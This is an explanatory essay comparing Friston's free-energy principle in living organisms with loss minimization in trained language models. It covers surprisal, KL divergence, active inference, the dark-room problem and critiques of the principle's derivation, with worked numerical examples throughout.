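# Free-energy minimization in organisms compared with loss minimization in trained models

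## Prediction, surprise and the two systems compared

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle to explain how living things persist. He argues that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimizing "variational free energy", an upper bound on how improbable its sensory input is, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also reduces prediction error, and the formulas are closely related. But error seems to have very different consequences in the two cases. A bacterium that keeps mispredicting its surroundings dies, whereas a language model that keeps mispredicting text has a high "loss", or error score, and engineers adjust or discard it. This difference may be fundamental, or it may only reflect the circumstances each predictor happens to be in.

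Microbes predict in a thin sense. When the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* gets warmer, it switches on genes suited to low oxygen, because warmth usually means that it has entered a gut, where oxygen will soon run short. *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections* (Brunke and Hube, 2014) describes two ways this can go wrong. A false alarm leaves the cell badly adapted to its current environment, and a missed signal leaves it unprepared for the next one. Both reduce fitness, the second severely, but neither means certain death. A single cell normally cannot correct the rule, which changes through evolution instead. When Tagkopoulos and colleagues bred *E. coli* in a laboratory where high oxygen followed high temperature, the anticipatory response largely disappeared, but this took many generations. A language model in everyday use is somewhat similar, since earlier errors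 shaped its predictor and it does not rewrite that predictor itself, but unlike the bacterium it cannot starve.

Writers disagree about how deep the contrast goes. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue that a language model has no physical mechanism that makes the consequences of being wrong serious enough to force a revision. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) stresses what the two cases share. It describes natural selection and machine learning with one equation, and derives from it the same balance of forces that Friston expresses as free energy. A shared equation cannot settle the matter by itself, because systems with different physical needs can follow the same equation, as a rabbit population and a savings account do when both grow exponentially.

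### Measuring a bad prediction

A probability model assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible observation, and the numbers add up to 1. The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, $-\ln q(x)$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.693 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.605 nats. The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their surprisals add, and two fair coin tosses have twice the surprisal of one.

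Surprisal differs from surprise in the everyday sense. Lundh (2026), reviewing the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, points out that people welcome pleasant surprises, whereas surprisal measures only improbability. Surprisal is also always relative to a model. Being surrounded by water, for example, has low surprisal under a model that suits a fish but high surprisal under one that suits a cat.

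Suppose that after the words "The cat sat on the", the next word is "mat" with probability 0.7, "floor" with probability 0.2 and "sofa" with probability 0.1. A model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Next word | True probability $p$ | Model probability $q$ | Surprisal $-\ln q$ (nats) | $p$ × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.485 |
| floor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.241 |
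| sofa | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.161 |

The last column adds up to 0.887 nats. This is the *cross-entropy*, the average surprisal of a model that bets according to $q$ in a world that behaves according to $p$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$$

A model with exactly the right probabilities would still meet some surprisal, because the next word really does vary. Its average would be 0.802 nats, the *entropy* of the true distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$. The remaining 0.085 nats are the price of having the wrong probabilities, and this excess is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

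$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value (from 0.085 to 0.092 in the example), so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Improving the model can remove the divergence from the loss but not the entropy, so a high loss doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad. Even a perfect predictor of fair coin tosses has a loss of 0.693 nats on every toss. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so nobody can tell from the loss alone how much of it comes from the model's errors.

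The entropy of the model's own probabilities (1.030 nats in the example) is easy to confuse with these quantities. It measures how widely the model spreads probability across the possible outcomes, regardless of which one is correct. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, measured it in GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, on three sets of a thousand mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 95.0% on the easiest set to 61.8% on the hardest, while the average entropy per set stayed within a range of 0.019 nats. These averages cover every token of every answer in a set, so they don't show whether entropy separates right answers from wrong ones within a set. Earlier work that Gamal Eldin cites found that entropy-based measures predict correctness better than chance.

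### How engineers train and run a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the *context*), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the many adjustable numbers inside the network.

In *pretraining*, the weights start more or less random. A program feeds the network passages from a huge body of text and computes the surprisal of each actual next token. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced that surprisal, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. For each prediction, the program has only the token that actually came next, not a set of probabilities like the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the example. The average surprisal over many such tokens is the *cross-entropy loss*.

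In the next stage, *post-training*, engineers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to outputs that people or automatic checks scored highly. The aim is no longer only to match a body of text.

During deployment, the weights usually stay fixed. The model produces probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats. There is ordinarily no correct next token to compare with, so there is no loss to compute, as there is in training or testing. A deployed model can still give a false answer, but that is a different kind of error, and the basic cycle has no step that detects it.

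Gamal Eldin makes this contrast precise with two conditions. A system is *informationally coupled* if its error signal helps determine its next state, and *energetically coupled* if it tends to dissipate more energy when the error is larger. Training meets the first condition, because errors determine how the weights change, but not the second, because on digital hardware a training step takes the same operations whether the loss is large or small. Deployment with fixed weights meets neither, so Gamal Eldin concludes that the deployed model "pays nothing" for its errors. For contexts of the same length, the model does the same amount of computing whether it splits its probability evenly between two tokens or puts 99% on one of them.

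Models that reason at length before they answer are a difficult case, because they often write more on harder problems and every extra token uses energy. Gamal Eldin replies that the weights still do not change and that the model performs more operations without changing the energy each one uses. This seems right as far as it goes, but much depends on what counts as the system's state. Gamal Eldin's definition includes "any persistent memory" along with the weights, so an agent that records its mistakes in a file and reads the file a week later would seem to be informationally coupled, even with frozen weights. Gamal Eldin leaves open whether self-correction within a single context should count as a limited form of regulation.

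### What an organism has to keep within bounds

An organism is an open system that takes in energy and matter and gives off heat and waste, and it cannot stop for long. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* describes living systems as "delicate", because stronger forces around them can easily disrupt them, and "dissipative", because their processes run far from equilibrium and need energy from outside. A stored file of weights needs very little by comparison, and can stay on a disk for years and still work as before.

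To stay alive, an organism has to keep certain internal variables, such as body temperature and heart rate in humans, within limits. *Homeostasis* is the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the coordinated processes that maintain the body's steady states. For example, sweating cools the body when it gets too warm. *Allostasis*, a term from Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer, is regulation that changes the internal state to meet a demand, including one that has not arrived yet. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the example of blood pressure, which rises briefly as a person stands up to prevent a faint. *Bridging physiology and psychology* describes the difference as one between feedback, which corrects a deviation after it occurs, and feedforward, which acts on a cue beforehand.

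Allostasis, the regulation of the body by prediction, helps organisms survive because a body that only reacted would often react too late. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth describes keeping the body alive as the primary duty of any brain, and predicting the body's condition as a means of controlling it. Friston's principle extends this idea to all organisms. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses the term "self-evidencing" for the related idea that an organism that keeps itself in the states its model expects gathers evidence for the model, and so for its own existence.

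The limits can be wide, however. Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, argue that the textbook picture of narrow, constant ranges reflects a bias towards mammals. During unusually long voluntary dives of nearly three hours, the oxygen pressure in a freshwater turtle's arteries can swing by more than 100 millimetres of mercury. When captive dolphins hold their breath, their blood pH falls from 7.54 to 7.35. Hibernating animals depart from their usual body temperature for long stretches. None of these changes is a sign of illness. This complicates the comparison with language models, because an unusual state need not be dangerous. The turtle's longest dive is rare but does it no harm, while a slow poisoning might pass through ordinary-looking states for some time. Any theory that ties improbability to danger has to explain why they should be linked.

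### Three senses of "stakes"

The claim that an organism has something at stake and a language model does not is ambiguous, because "stakes" can mean at least three things. Stakes are *causal* if the system's persistence depends on the outcome, *normative* if the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own, and *felt* if the outcome matters in the system's experience. All three usually occur together in a healthy, wide-awake human being, which is perhaps why they are so easy to confuse, but they can also occur separately. For example, a patient under deep general anaesthesia has a great deal at stake causally but feels nothing, while a chess player may feel the loss of a friendly game keenly without being in any danger.

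A thermostat has none of the three. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the room stays at 15, the thermostat has in a sense failed, but the standard belongs to whoever turned the dial. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, describe such norms as derived. Their examples are robots, cars and coffee machines, and they note that the same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. The thermostat's existence also does not depend on the warmth of the room. The thermostat counts against the idea that coupling gives a system something to lose. Together with its heater, it meets both of Gamal Eldin's conditions, because it changes state in response to error and burns more fuel the colder the room is, yet nobody would say that the heating system has a life to protect.

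A candle flame helps to keep itself burning. Its heat keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporizes the wax and draws in fresh oxygen (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009). If it stops doing these things it goes out, so its stakes are causal (enactive philosophers, who tie mind to the self-maintenance of living things, would speak of something like "precariousness"). There is no reason to think that it feels anything. *Living systems* starts from the observation that we do not say a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. Mossio and colleagues nevertheless hold that a flame has norms of its own, because its activity is a condition of its existence and so there is a way it "must" behave, which no designer laid down. They do not assign functions to its parts, because the parts all contribute to one overall pattern and none has a distinct job. Their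 view implies that hurricanes have norms too. Anyone who finds that too permissive needs a further condition that cells meet and flames do not.

Barandiaran and Egbert observe that we can say a bacterium failed to move up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet failed to follow its orbit. To find out where this kind of failure comes from, they built a model of a minimal cell with a simple metabolism and a mechanism for climbing gradients. In some conditions the cell is viable. In others, which they call precarious, it is still running but tends to die unless its surroundings change, so it can be doing badly without yet being dead. This gives one possible standard, based on the cell's own metabolism, by which behaviour is good to the extent that it changes conditions in the direction that would bring the cell back to viability.

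Whether a bacterium also feels anything is a separate question. Seth does not hold that all life is conscious, but he reports the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane provides a physical basis for feeling. On the evidence so far, a bacterium has causal stakes, and it also has normative stakes if Barandiaran and Egbert are right, but it may well have no felt stakes.

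If a laboratory deletes language models with a poor loss, then whether a given model persists depends on how well it predicts, which is a causal stake of a kind. But the model ordinarily plays no part in keeping itself going. People store the file, pay for the electricity and decide what counts as a poor loss.

Arguments about organisms and language models often switch between these senses without justification. For example, "errors do not change what this system is" is a claim about causes, but people easily move from it to "nothing matters to this system", which is most naturally read as a claim about experience. Others move from a claim about mechanism to the opposite conclusion. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a LessWrong post, argues that anyone who accepts the free-energy principle should think it *more* likely that language models are conscious. Seth takes the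 same principle as support for tying consciousness to life, and starts from the observation that living systems have "skin in the game" because they constantly maintain themselves. That observation concerns causal stakes. Seth needs a further argument to show that those stakes are felt, and the commenter needs one to get from shared mathematics to experience.

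## How the free-energy principle ties prediction to staying alive

Friston's argument starts from the fact that some things last and tries to derive prediction from it mathematically. If every step holds, a creature's prediction errors bear on its survival as a matter of principle, whatever its chemistry and whether or not it has a brain. But "expected" means something rather different at the end of the argument than it does at the start.

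### From lasting to low surprisal

Of all the states that the matter in a fish could be in, the fish occupies a tiny fraction, and it keeps coming back to them. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, put this in general terms. They describe a system by a set of variables $x$, which change partly through a regular flow $f(x)$ and partly through random fluctuations $\omega$:

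$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$$

They argue that a system with measurable characteristics must settle into a set of states it keeps revisiting, its *attracting set*. Its *steady-state density*, $p(x)$, describes how often the system is in each state. The system's characteristic states have a high probability under this density and so a low surprisal. At this stage "expected" just means "usual", and the claim is close to a tautology.

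The next step has more to it. Left to themselves, random fluctuations would spread the system over more and more states, as ink spreads in water. If the density nevertheless stays the same, the flow must be undoing the spreading. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how probabilities change over time, then fixes the form of the flow:

$$f(x) = (Q-\Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x), \qquad \Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

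Here $\Gamma$ measures the strength of the fluctuations, and the term containing it lowers surprisal by moving the system back towards its more common states. The term containing $Q$ moves the system among equally probable states, which allows rhythms such as breathing.

Suppose someone's body temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Surprisal then grows with the square of the deviation from the mean, so it is 8 nats higher at 39 °C than at 37 °C. The average flow is proportional to the deviation, so the body pulls its temperature back harder the further it strays. The body's return to its set point is the same motion as its descent on surprisal.

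A marble that someone keeps jostling in a bowl also has a steady-state density, and it tends to roll toward positions with lower surprisal. Friston and colleagues accept that the principle is this general, and hold that the internal and active parts of anything that persists will "look as if" they are trying to minimize surprisal. They call such systems sentient, but only in the sense of responding to sensory impressions, so the argument does not address whether such systems feel that anything is at stake.

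The argument is also conditional. If a system lasts, it mostly stays in low-surprisal states. This treats the system as if it were in a steady state, which no growing, ageing organism strictly is. It follows that something that cannot return from its high-surprisal states will stop being the kind of thing it is, which is the basis for the idea that lasting error threatens existence. But surprisal here depends on how often the creature is in each state, so the argument does not yet involve the creature predicting anything.

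### A bound that a creature could compute

Prediction comes in because a creature has no direct access to its own surprisal. Hohwy, in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* (2015), explains why. To find out how improbable its present input is, a brain would have to average over an infinite number of copies of itself in all sorts of states. What it can have is a *generative model*, a probability distribution $p(o,s)$ over sensory observations $o$ and their hidden causes $s$. (In this literature $p$ is the creature's model and $q$ its current beliefs, so the letters have different jobs from the ones they had in the example of the cat and the mat.)

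Even with a model in hand, the surprisal of an observation can be out of reach, because computing it means adding up the probabilities of every combination of causes that might have produced the observation. With a hundred causes, each either present or absent, the sum has about $10^{30}$ terms. Variational free energy avoids this sum. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, define it in a form equivalent to this one:

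$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)}_{\text{divergence}} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprisal}}$$

The divergence compares the creature's beliefs about the causes with the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give it, the *exact posterior*. A divergence is never negative, so free energy can never be lower than surprisal, and a creature that pushes free energy down is pushing down a ceiling on its surprisal. Neither term is any easier to compute than before, but together they equal another pair of terms:

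$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

*Complexity* is how far the creature has moved its beliefs from its prior, the beliefs it held before the observation. *Accuracy* is how well the new beliefs account for the observation, measured as an average log probability. A creature can compute both if it has a model and its beliefs are simple enough.

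This solves the problem of the long sum, but not the one Hohwy describes. A creature with a poor model can still compute its free energy, but the result is a bound on surprisal under that poor model. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) solve this second problem by equating the generative model with the steady-state density, a step on which much of the argument depends. What the creature's model makes probable is then, by definition, what usually happens to creatures of its kind.

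Suppose a cell "expects" nutrient nearby with probability 0.9, meaning only that some chemical state inside it functions as that number. Its receptor binds with probability 0.8 if nutrient is near and 0.2 if it is not. The receptor is currently unbound. Under the model, this has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so its surprisal is 1.347 nats.

| Situation | Belief that nutrient is near | Divergence | Surprisal | Complexity | Inaccuracy (minus accuracy) | Free energy |
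|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbound, beliefs left at the prior | 0.900 | 0.124 | 1.347 | 0 | 1.471 | 1.471 |
| Unbound, after exact updating | 0.692 | 0 | 1.347 | 0.164 | 1.183 | 1.347 |
| Bound after a move, after exact updating | 0.973 | 0 | 0.301 | 0.040 | 0.261 | 0.301 |

In the second row, the cell has updated its beliefs to fit the observation better. Moving away from the prior adds 0.164 nats to free energy, but the better fit more than offsets this, and free energy falls by 0.124 nats overall. Updating the beliefs again can't lower it further, because they are already the best ones the model allows. In the third row, the cell has swum somewhere else, started again from its prior of 0.9, and found its receptor bound. Perception closed the gap between free energy and surprisal, but lowering surprisal itself took action. This holds as long as the model stays fixed, which is an important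 condition.

### Acting so that the prediction comes true

In Friston's *active inference*, a creature can revise its beliefs to fit what it observes (*epistemic* inference) or change what it observes to fit its beliefs (*instrumental* inference). Hohwy compares epistemic inference to a scientist revising a hypothesis. Instrumental inference is like a scientist keeping the hypothesis and controlling the conditions until the predicted result appears. On Hohwy's account, bodily movement is instrumental inference. The brain predicts how the arm will feel in its new position, and reflexes move the arm until it feels that way.

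Philosophers disagree about whether perception or action is more basic. Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, calls Hohwy's reading "Helmholtzian", after the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought of perception as unconscious inference. Ramstead and colleagues take the opposite view, that perception is just one part of selecting actions.

Instrumental inference needs some predictions that change little in response to evidence. If a freezing person's predicted body temperature fell along with their actual temperature, there would be no error to correct and no reason to shiver. The prediction has to stay near 37 °C while the body is at 35 °C, so it works as a set point. In this framework, a prediction is hard to revise when it has high *precision*, a weight that reflects how reliable the organism takes it to be.

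Active inference writes goals as prior beliefs, but a set point may not be a prediction. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 does not forecast 20 degrees. The textbook that Lundh reviews describes an "optimism bias" in creatures that believe they will end up where they need to be. Lundh finds this hard to accept for bacteria, which seem too simple to hold beliefs about how likely things are, and adds that prescriptions do not reduce to descriptions. A defender can answer that behaviour alone never distinguishes goals from predictions. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain likely or may just hate getting wet, and combining both into one prior loses nothing that an observer could have measured. That seems right about behaviour, but "belief" then covers two very different things, estimates that should match the facts and goals that the organism acts to achieve.

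*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that an agent without preferences has the lowest free energy when its beliefs match the causes of its input. An example is a volunteer in a laboratory task who judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting and doesn't need the dots to move in any particular direction. Minimizing free energy is tied to survival only when an agent has preferences, because its free energy is then lowest when it also gets the input it prefers.

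A creature that plans cannot use variational free energy alone, because the observations it needs are still in the future. It scores each possible course of action, or *policy* $\pi$, by its *expected free energy*:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid \pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde{p}(o)\big]}_{\text{fit with preferences}}$$

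Policies with lower scores are better. The first term measures how much the creature expects to learn. In the second, $\tilde{p}(o)$ is the distribution of observations it prefers. The averages are taken over what the creature thinks would happen under the policy.

After its disappointing reading, the cell can take another reading at the same spot, where it now gives nutrient a probability of 0.692, or move to a fresh spot, where it starts from 0.9. Suppose it prefers a bound receptor with probability 0.74, the frequency its own model implies. It expects to gain more information by staying (0.166 nats against 0.073), because it is less sure about this spot, but moving has a lower average surprise relative to its preferences (0.573 nats against 0.703). Subtracting the information from the surprise gives 0.54 for staying and 0.50 for moving, so the cell chooses the lower total and moves. With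 weaker preferences, it would have stayed to find out more.

### Evidence for oneself, and by whose standard

In statistics, a model's *evidence* is the probability it assigns to the data. Lowering surprisal therefore raises the model's evidence, which is the formal basis of Hohwy's term "self-evidencing".

The term "self-evidencing" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for explanations that are supported by the thing they explain. Overnight rain explains why the pavement is wet, and the wet pavement may be the only evidence that it rained. This circularity is harmless because the wet pavement really does support the idea that it rained. Hohwy sees brains in the same position, since the brain's model explains the sensory input and the input is the evidence for the model. Action adds to the circularity because the creature also helps to produce the input, much as a person who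 reads only newspapers they agree with finds plenty of evidence for their world view. A creature's success at self-evidencing therefore shows that its model suits the small part of the world it samples, which may be all the creature needs, but shows little about the rest.

Hohwy also uses self-evidencing to explain how a creature can be wrong by its own standard, which is the normative sense of "stakes". Suppose an animal once reacts to a sheep the way it reacts to dogs. This is a mistake if the animal's category is "dog", but not if it is "dog or sheep". We can't determine which category is correct from a full description of the animal's wiring, because the wiring determines what the animal *would* do but not what it *should* do. Having a teacher label the examples doesn't solve the problem either, since the standard would then be the teacher's.

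Hohwy derives the standard for what a system should believe from the system's existence. A system that exists keeps its free energy low on average, which brings its beliefs closer to the exact posterior, the beliefs it should hold given its model and input. Its beliefs can still differ from the posterior at any one moment, because free energy only has to fall over time, and these differences count as errors. Hohwy adds that existing and minimizing surprisal are the same thing for this kind of system, so survival is not a goal that it already knows about and minimizes surprisal to reach.

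The free-energy account provides a standard of error that doesn't depend on an outside observer. By this standard, the cell that kept its belief at 0.9 after an unbound reading was wrong by 0.124 nats. That figure measures the error in its inference, given a prior of 0.9 and the receptor's reliability. A creature can draw perfect inferences from a model that is terrible for it. Barandiaran and Egbert's minimal cell did badly by a different standard, when its metabolism was heading for collapse. The two standards agree only where the model already favours the states in which the creature can live.

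Hohwy leaves open whether artificial systems that run active-inference algorithms, but do not organize or maintain themselves, have norms of this kind. Calling a system's training "self-supervised" does not establish whether it has them. In machine learning, the term means training a system to predict hidden parts of its data, as in the pretraining of language models. Hohwy regards this as a kind of supervised learning in which the data provide the supervision, and reserves the term "truly" unsupervised learning for a system that relies only on itself for its standards.

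### The dark room

If creatures avoid surprisal, one might expect them to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing unpredictable happens in such a room, so a creature that stayed would have very little prediction error, but it would eventually starve. Thornton, Friston and Clark set out this puzzle in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher, with Friston as the physicist. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated the objection in a book that Lundh quotes.

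The standard reply is that surprisal is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes $H[S]$, the long-run average surprisal of states considered by themselves, from $H[S\mid m]$, the average given a model $m$. A dark room lowers the first but not the second if $m$ makes light, food and company probable. The paper suggests that natural selection could have supplied parts of such a model, for example an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. Lundh, who thinks the objection fails, points out that some animals live in caves and that their models presumably suit caves. Similarly, in an empty patch of water the cell's reading is always "unbound", but each such reading still has a surprisal of 1.347 nats as long as the prior stays at 0.9.

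But the prior need not stay at 0.9. A cell that learned from a long famine might end up with a prior of 0.1. The probability of an unbound receptor would then be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and its surprisal 0.301 nats, the same as for the well-fed cell with its receptor bound. Free energy would be as low for a cell that learned to expect no food as for one that found it, even though the first cell would starve. Critics make the same point about people. Hunger in a dark room is very predictable, since it only gets worse, but predicting it accurately does not give someone a motive to get up and eat.

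Defenders have two answers. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), argue that some homeostatic predictions have innately high precision, so experience hardly changes them. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), describe this as a bias towards favourable predictions, such as a full belly and stable blood sugar, which the agent acts to fulfil. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), appeal instead to expected free energy, which rewards exploration and so leads the creature out of the room.

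Curiosity alone does not solve the dark-room problem. It makes the creature leave the room, but it does not prioritize food over other sources of information, and in the example above it favoured staying in the poor spot. Food matters only through the preferences. The solution therefore has to come from predictions that persist despite contrary evidence. These cannot be forecasts, because the evidence in the dark room points to more darkness.

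Such a prediction arguably concerns what is *usual* for this kind of creature, which is what the steady-state density describes. Usual states and viable states overlap heavily, since kinds of creature whose usual states killed them have died out. But they differ in some cases, such as the turtle's longest dive, which is unusual but harmless, or a chronic illness, which can be usual but harmful. Van de Cruys and colleagues themselves say that there are "no fixed hierarchies" among predictions and give the example of a hunger striker. Presumably a political conviction has come to outweigh the prediction of a full stomach, in which case the striker may be keeping the most heavily weighted errors small until death.

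Defining "expected" as "viable" could rule such cases out. The textbook that Lundh reviews comes close to this when it says that a creature's comfort zone "stipulatively defines" the states it must be in to be that thing. The claim that creatures survive by keeping to expected states would then be true by definition, since it would mean only that they stay alive by keeping to the states in which they stay alive. *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) treats the dark room as a cluster of related concerns rather than a single argument. The concern that the principle is empty seems harder to answer than the original puzzle about why anybody leaves the room.

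In 2015 Hohwy described the free-energy principle as in need of further evidence, but later came to see it as conceptual analysis combined with mathematics, which no observation could refute. Experiments can test only the more specific theories that researchers build with it, for example about how the brain passes prediction errors from one level to the next. This position is reasonable, but it matters for the comparison with language models. If the principle is a way of describing whatever persists, it cannot also show that organisms need to predict well in order to live. That claim has to rest on facts about which priors organisms have and how they got them, because a system with the same mathematics and different priors could minimize free energy just as successfully without benefiting from it.

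### Gaps in the derivation

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) checked the mathematical argument in the version that Friston published in 2013 and found that several steps did not follow. They mainly disputed the step from "this system persists" to "its internal states encode beliefs about the world outside".

Friston divided a system's variables into internal ones, external ones, and a "Markov blanket" of sensory and active ones in between. He claimed in his "free energy lemma" that one can rewrite the motion of the internal and active variables as a descent on free energy, with beliefs that depend only on the internal variables. Biehl and colleagues constructed simple linear systems with random noise that meet his conditions, and proved that no such beliefs exist for some of them. They also showed that the two definitions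 of a Markov blanket in Friston's papers, one based on which variables influence which and one on statistical independence, do not imply each other.

Their other main result applies even where suitable beliefs exist. Free energy is surprisal plus a divergence. Descent on free energy produces the same motion as descent on surprisal if the divergence stays constant as the internal and active variables move, even if it isn't zero. Similarly, a ball rolls down a hill the same way at sea level or on a high plateau. The beliefs can therefore be arbitrarily far from the exact posterior, and Biehl and colleagues conclude that Friston had not justified reading the motion as Bayesian inference.

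Friston and colleagues answered within six months. They granted that some of these observations were correct but maintained that "none confound the FEP". They explained that the principle applies only to blankets that arise because no variable is influenced by all the others, a condition not made explicit in the early papers. They added that a system's beliefs depend on the *average* internal state for each state of the blanket, whereas the critics had used the internal state at a given moment. They agreed that the divergence can have any size but replied that its size does not affect the motion.

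They concede that nothing guarantees a constant divergence, but maintain that one can always interpret a system's settling into a steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". Their example is a mercury thermometer, which one can describe either as a physical object responding to heat or as a device inferring the room's temperature.

Biehl and colleagues had already acknowledged that the newer versions, which use averaged internal states, escape their counterexamples, but they raised a different doubt. The average internal state for a given blanket state depends only on the blanket, and the actual internal state can differ from that average, so it is unclear how far the actual interior can be said to hold the belief.

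The reply preserves the description of the motion but weakens the idea that survival depends on getting things right. If the size of the divergence makes no difference, a system can persist while the beliefs ascribed to it are badly wrong, so we cannot infer from its persistence that it predicts well. Biehl and colleagues note that their critique does not apply to work that simply assumes an agent that minimizes free energy, as in the example of the cell. In such work, the modeller assumes the link between prediction and survival by giving the agent preferences for the observations that would keep it alive.

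## What a language model minimizes, and where the mathematics coincides

If prediction affects survival only through the priors an organism happens to have, a system could share the mathematics of free energy without facing the same danger to its survival. Whether a language model is such a system depends partly on how much of the mathematics it shares, which differs between stages of training. Pretraining reduces surprisal itself, while one common form of post-training reduces a variational free energy, exactly as the formula defines it.

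### The loss, token by token

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. A model that works this way is *autoregressive*. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

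$$-\ln p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, and the pretraining loss is the average per token. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the passage has a surprisal of 3.324 nats, or 0.831 per token. The third token contributes 2.303 nats of the total.

To produce its probabilities, the network first computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. If the token that actually comes next is $y$, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is simple:

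$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big(-\ln p_\theta(y)\big)=p_\theta(k)-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

The last symbol equals 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, so the slope is literally a prediction error, the predicted probability minus the outcome. In the earlier example, the model gave "mat", "floor" and "sofa" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the next word is "mat", the errors are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A step of size 0.1 against the slope raises the score of "mat" by 0.05 and lowers the others by 0.03 and 0.02. The probability of "mat" rises to 0.519, and its surprisal falls from 0.693 to 0.656 nats.

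Real training uses these errors to adjust the weights rather than adjusting the scores directly. The same weights are used in every context, so a step that makes "mat" more likely here also shifts predictions in unrelated passages, for better or worse. Because "mat" follows 70% of the time, the errors average −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over many occurrences of the sentence. These averages reach zero only when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and even then the model has an error on each individual token.

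### No hidden causes, no gap

A plain autoregressive model assigns probabilities to tokens and to nothing else. Its layers compute a great many intermediate numbers, but these follow deterministically from the context, and the model has no probability distribution over them that could be right or wrong. Without hidden causes, the divergence term in free energy disappears, which leaves

$$F=-\ln p_\theta(o)$$

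with the text as the observation $o$. The loss is surprisal itself, and the gap between free energy and surprisal is zero.

The gap is zero because the language model doesn't have to approximate anything. It only has to add up one term per token in its vocabulary, whereas an organism may face too many combinations of causes to add up. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives their vocabulary size as more than 100,000 tokens.

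A zero gap is also little evidence that the model is good. The model in the "mat" example has a zero gap, but its wrong probabilities add an average of 0.085 nats to its loss per prediction. This extra loss is a divergence between the world and the model, whereas the free-energy gap is a divergence between a system's beliefs and what its own model implies. Both are KL divergences, so they are easy to confuse.

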